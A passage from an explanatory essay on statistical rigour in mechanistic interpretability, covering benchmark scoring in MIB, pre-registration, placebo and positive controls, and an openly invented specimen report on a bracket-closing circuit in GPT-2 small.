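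*Beyond Correctness* (2026) counted controls more directly, but in a neighbouring field. It audited 25 ablation comparisons in research on models for tabular data. Eighteen of them explicitly made one type of claim. Of the controls for that claim, only one met all of the study's requirements, 11 failed at least one, and six were described too vaguely to judge. None of these audits used a representative sample, and none counted how many circuit papers include a placebo, an off-target task or a positive control.

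### Shared tasks and shared review

With a common benchmark, researchers have fewer choices to make. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues fix the tasks, the models, the metrics and the corrupted prompts paired with each clean prompt. Researchers search for circuits on training data, adjust their settings on validation data and try out methods on a public test set. Leaderboard scores come from a private test set. For IOI, that set contains names and objects absent from the public training and test data, so a method can't succeed by fitting particular names.

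MIB scores each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and combines the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Here *f*(*C*<sub>k</sub>) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components which help with the task. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 when they keep less than half of the edges and 0.5 when they keep more, its CPR is 1, the same as if its circuits always matched the model, but its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

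If these formulas are taken literally, half of each score comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, far larger than any circuit a researcher would try to explain. MIB also ranks search methods, not individual circuits. A high rank makes a method's circuits more credible in general, but a researcher still has to test the specific circuit they make a claim about.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for review to continue after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn group operations. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

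Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers would post replications, negative results and partial results that are too small for a paper. They would also debate guidelines there, with the evidence attached, and software would track which claims depend on which assumptions. The paper's sample guidelines are fairly general, such as running the method on null baselines and reporting negative cases. The site had no users when the paper was written, so it is unclear whether researchers would contribute.

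### What to fix before the confirmatory run

A researcher could follow all of these proposals but still run ten versions of a test and highlight the best one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires researchers to report their choice of target, but acknowledges that its workflow doesn't prevent them from choosing one that favours their preferred explanation.

Fixing the choices in advance gives more protection, but it makes sense only for *confirmatory* work, which tests a hypothesis. Searching for a circuit is *exploratory* work, which looks for a hypothesis, so the researcher should be free to try any ablation, metric or threshold. The workflow exempts exploratory work for the same reason. But the scores from the search can't also be used to test the circuit.

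Before the confirmatory run, the researcher writes down:

- the claim and the exact circuit it refers to
- the primary replacement value and why it suits the claim
- the comparison group and the number of random sets in it
- the metric, including its zero point and the order of averaging
- the threshold for success
- the prompts reserved for the test
- the result that would count against the claim

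*Pre-registration* means depositing this plan, with a date, before seeing the results. Eftekharizadeh followed a similar discipline in the study of models that explain their own answers, using separate groups of questions to develop the methods, choose settings such as the layer, and run the final test. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well it represented the variable, because choosing it by how well the intervention worked would have biased the test towards the desired result. Eftekharizadeh analysed each test set once and reported the two methods that had failed during development.

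The plan can also specify what happens after a failure. In *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026), if a criterion wasn't met, the researchers had to suspend the claim and run a fixed set of diagnostics. They could then set a new criterion, but only before collecting the data it would apply to. They used this procedure once and reported it. They also interpreted a result only if control models showed no significant effect, because a faulty pipeline had once produced a significant result when there was no real effect.

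In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a study of simple recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed pre-registered thresholds. It is hard to know how many of those 13 were false, because a threshold can be too strict.

### Reporting the alternatives

The report should list every variant the researcher ran, including those that crashed, found no circuit or gave an unwelcome score. It should also give the number of discarded cases and the reasons for discarding them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does this well. Its ablation test could not assess 191 of 600 features, 141 because the associated token never occurred in the test text and 50 because it occurred too rarely. The excluded features had a median enrichment of 52.6, compared with 55.4 for the rest, so the exclusions did not noticeably favour the strongest features.

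Faithfulness and necessity should be measured with the same replacement value, because a mild value raises the faithfulness score and a harsh value raises the necessity score. The report should also give the scores under other values beside the primary one. Noël did something similar for Gemma 3 1B by reporting results under two rules for choosing tokens. Apparent disagreement made up 11.9% of the variance at each autoencoder's own tokens, but at shared tokens it fell to 2.4% under one rule and 6.3% under the other. Noël conceded that the result partly depended on the rule.

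Before writing that two variants disagree, the researcher needs to test the difference directly. For two faithfulness scores, they can resample the prompts many times, compute both scores on each resampled set and take the middle 95% of the differences. Separate significance tests can't replace this, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' results showed. For example, Miller and colleagues' gap between mean and resampled values was significant for heads but not for edges. If, to use invented figures, the gap were 20 points for heads, with a standard error of 5, and 12 points for edges, with a standard error of 8, the two gaps would differ by 8 points. That difference would have a standard error of about 9.4 if the estimates were independent, so there would be no good reason to think that the replacement value matters more for heads.

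*Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides paired comparisons of this kind and a reporting checklist. Its tests, which included the IOI task in GPT-2 small, found that some differences between methods lacked statistical support.

### A specimen report

The report below is invented, including the circuit and every number. The task is to close a bracket with the right symbol, ")" or "]". The researcher wrote the plan after finding the circuit but before testing it on new prompts.

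| Plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Eight named attention heads are enough for GPT-2 small to choose the right closing bracket |
| Ablation | Whole outputs of heads, at every token position, on clean runs; MLP blocks stay active |
| Primary replacement value | Mean at each position over 400 reference prompts, half with each type of bracket |
| Reason | This removes the type of bracket but keeps the signal that a bracket should close |
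| Other replacement values | Corrupted (from a copy of the prompt with the other type of bracket) and zero |
| Metric | Average logit of the right bracket minus that of the wrong one, with all 144 heads ablated as the zero point |
| Comparison group | 199 random sets of eight heads from the same layers, without the circuit's heads |
| Off-target task | Choosing a single or double closing quotation mark |
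| Positive control | A small transformer trained to contain a known six-head bracket circuit |
| Data | 500 prompts for the search and 500 new ones for the test, all of equal length and in pairs that differ only in the bracket |
| Evidence against the claim | Faithfulness below 70% with any of the three values; placebo *p* of 0.05 or more; an off-target loss at least half as large as the target loss |

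The full model has a logit difference of 4.00 on the test prompts. With every head at a fixed value, the model can't distinguish the two types of bracket, so its average logit difference is 0. With every head at its corrupted value, the model gives the corrupted prompt's answer, and the average is −4.00.

| Replacement value | Logit difference, circuit alone | Faithfulness (95% interval) | Logit difference, circuit ablated | Necessity |
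|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (primary) | 3.28 | 82% (79 to 85) | 1.20 | 70% |
| Corrupted | 2.40 | 80% (77 to 83) | −1.60 | 70% |
| Zero | 1.40 | 35% (31 to 39) | 0.80 | 80% |

The remaining tests use mean values.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Placebo | Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 2.80. The random sets lower it by 0.30 on average (middle 90%: −0.10 to 0.90; largest: 1.40), so *p* = 1/200 = 0.005 |
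| Off-target task | The logit difference for quotation marks falls from 3.50 to 3.29, a loss of 6%, compared with 70% for brackets |
| Positive control | The known circuit has a faithfulness of 96%. With one of its six heads missing, it falls below 70% in five cases out of six |
| Other runs | Of four searches, two found these eight heads, one found a ninth and one crashed. The researcher dropped accuracy as a metric during the search because it stayed at 99% |

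The scores for mean and corrupted values differ by 2 points (95% interval −1 to 5), so there is little sign of a real difference between these two ablations. The scores for mean and zero values clearly differ, by 47 points (42 to 52).

The zero row counts against the planned claim, because the eight heads alone reach only 35%. The researcher can't dismiss the row by arguing that zeros are unnatural, since they were just as unnatural when the row was put in the plan. The results do support the narrower claim that when the other heads keep their average output for bracket prompts, these eight heads carry most of the information about which bracket to close. The researcher worded this claim after seeing the results, but the evidence for it comes from the planned primary test.

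The high necessity with zeros is not enough to support the original claim either. The gap between 35% and 80% shows that the heads' effects do not simply add up. Perhaps the circuit needs a constant signal from the other heads, or perhaps the zeros disrupt later layers in some other way. Finding out would take a new exploratory study. A smaller concern is that one incomplete circuit out of six still passed in the positive control, so the real circuit could also be missing a head.

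### Objections to reporting standards

One objection is that controls can take too much compute. The placebo test in the specimen takes about 100,000 runs (199 × 500) of a small model, which could be too many for a large one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that 20 null draws can be enough for a p-value below 0.05. In this test, 20 draws would take only 10,000 runs. For comparison, patching each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts would take over three million runs, although gradient-based searches need far fewer. Several other nulls, such as shuffling labels or rotating activations, need at most one run of the model.

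However, 20 draws are too few to correct for multiple tests, as Kadir and Sonntag's 12 tests showed. Repeating a full circuit search on 20 random networks would also take about 20 times as much compute as the original search. A researcher with limited compute could run the less demanding placebos for every claim and repeat the search only for the most important one.

Others worry that fixed rules will hold back a young field that hasn't settled on good methods. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should cover only minimal requirements, stay open to revision and serve as "Guides, not Doctrines". They point to biology, where the MIAME standard lists the minimum information a report on a microarray experiment should contain. Lin and Liu consider the worry that researchers would fill in the required sections without much thought. They suggest that reviewers judge whether the assumptions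 and tests are substantive, which depends on reviewers having the time and expertise.

A standard could also lock in a poor method. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues made controlled edits to known circuits, including the IOI circuit, to produce rival circuits of equal size. The circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well sometimes scored higher on faithfulness under intervention. They found similar errors in ordinary automated searches. If a field rewarded only that score, search methods could improve on it while finding circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

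This is a strong argument against making any one faithfulness score compulsory, but a much weaker one against disclosure, because Geng and colleagues' result is a reason for every report to include the exact ablation and some alternatives. The problem is worse for benchmarks, which have to choose a score. MIB reduces this problem slightly by reporting two scores, but both rely on the same kind of ablation.

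Finally, collecting many ablations in one report may mix answers to different questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that the word "circuit" can refer to different *estimands*, the exact quantities a method is meant to measure, which makes papers hard to compare. In the specimen, the three faithfulness scores average 66%, but that figure doesn't describe the circuit under any of the ablations. A report can avoid this problem by keeping a separate row for each replacement value and stating the question it addresses. The problem is more serious for Mahale's filing criterion, which combines conclusions from every type of ablation into a single share. A regulator could avoid it by applying the criterion separately to the specifications that address each question.
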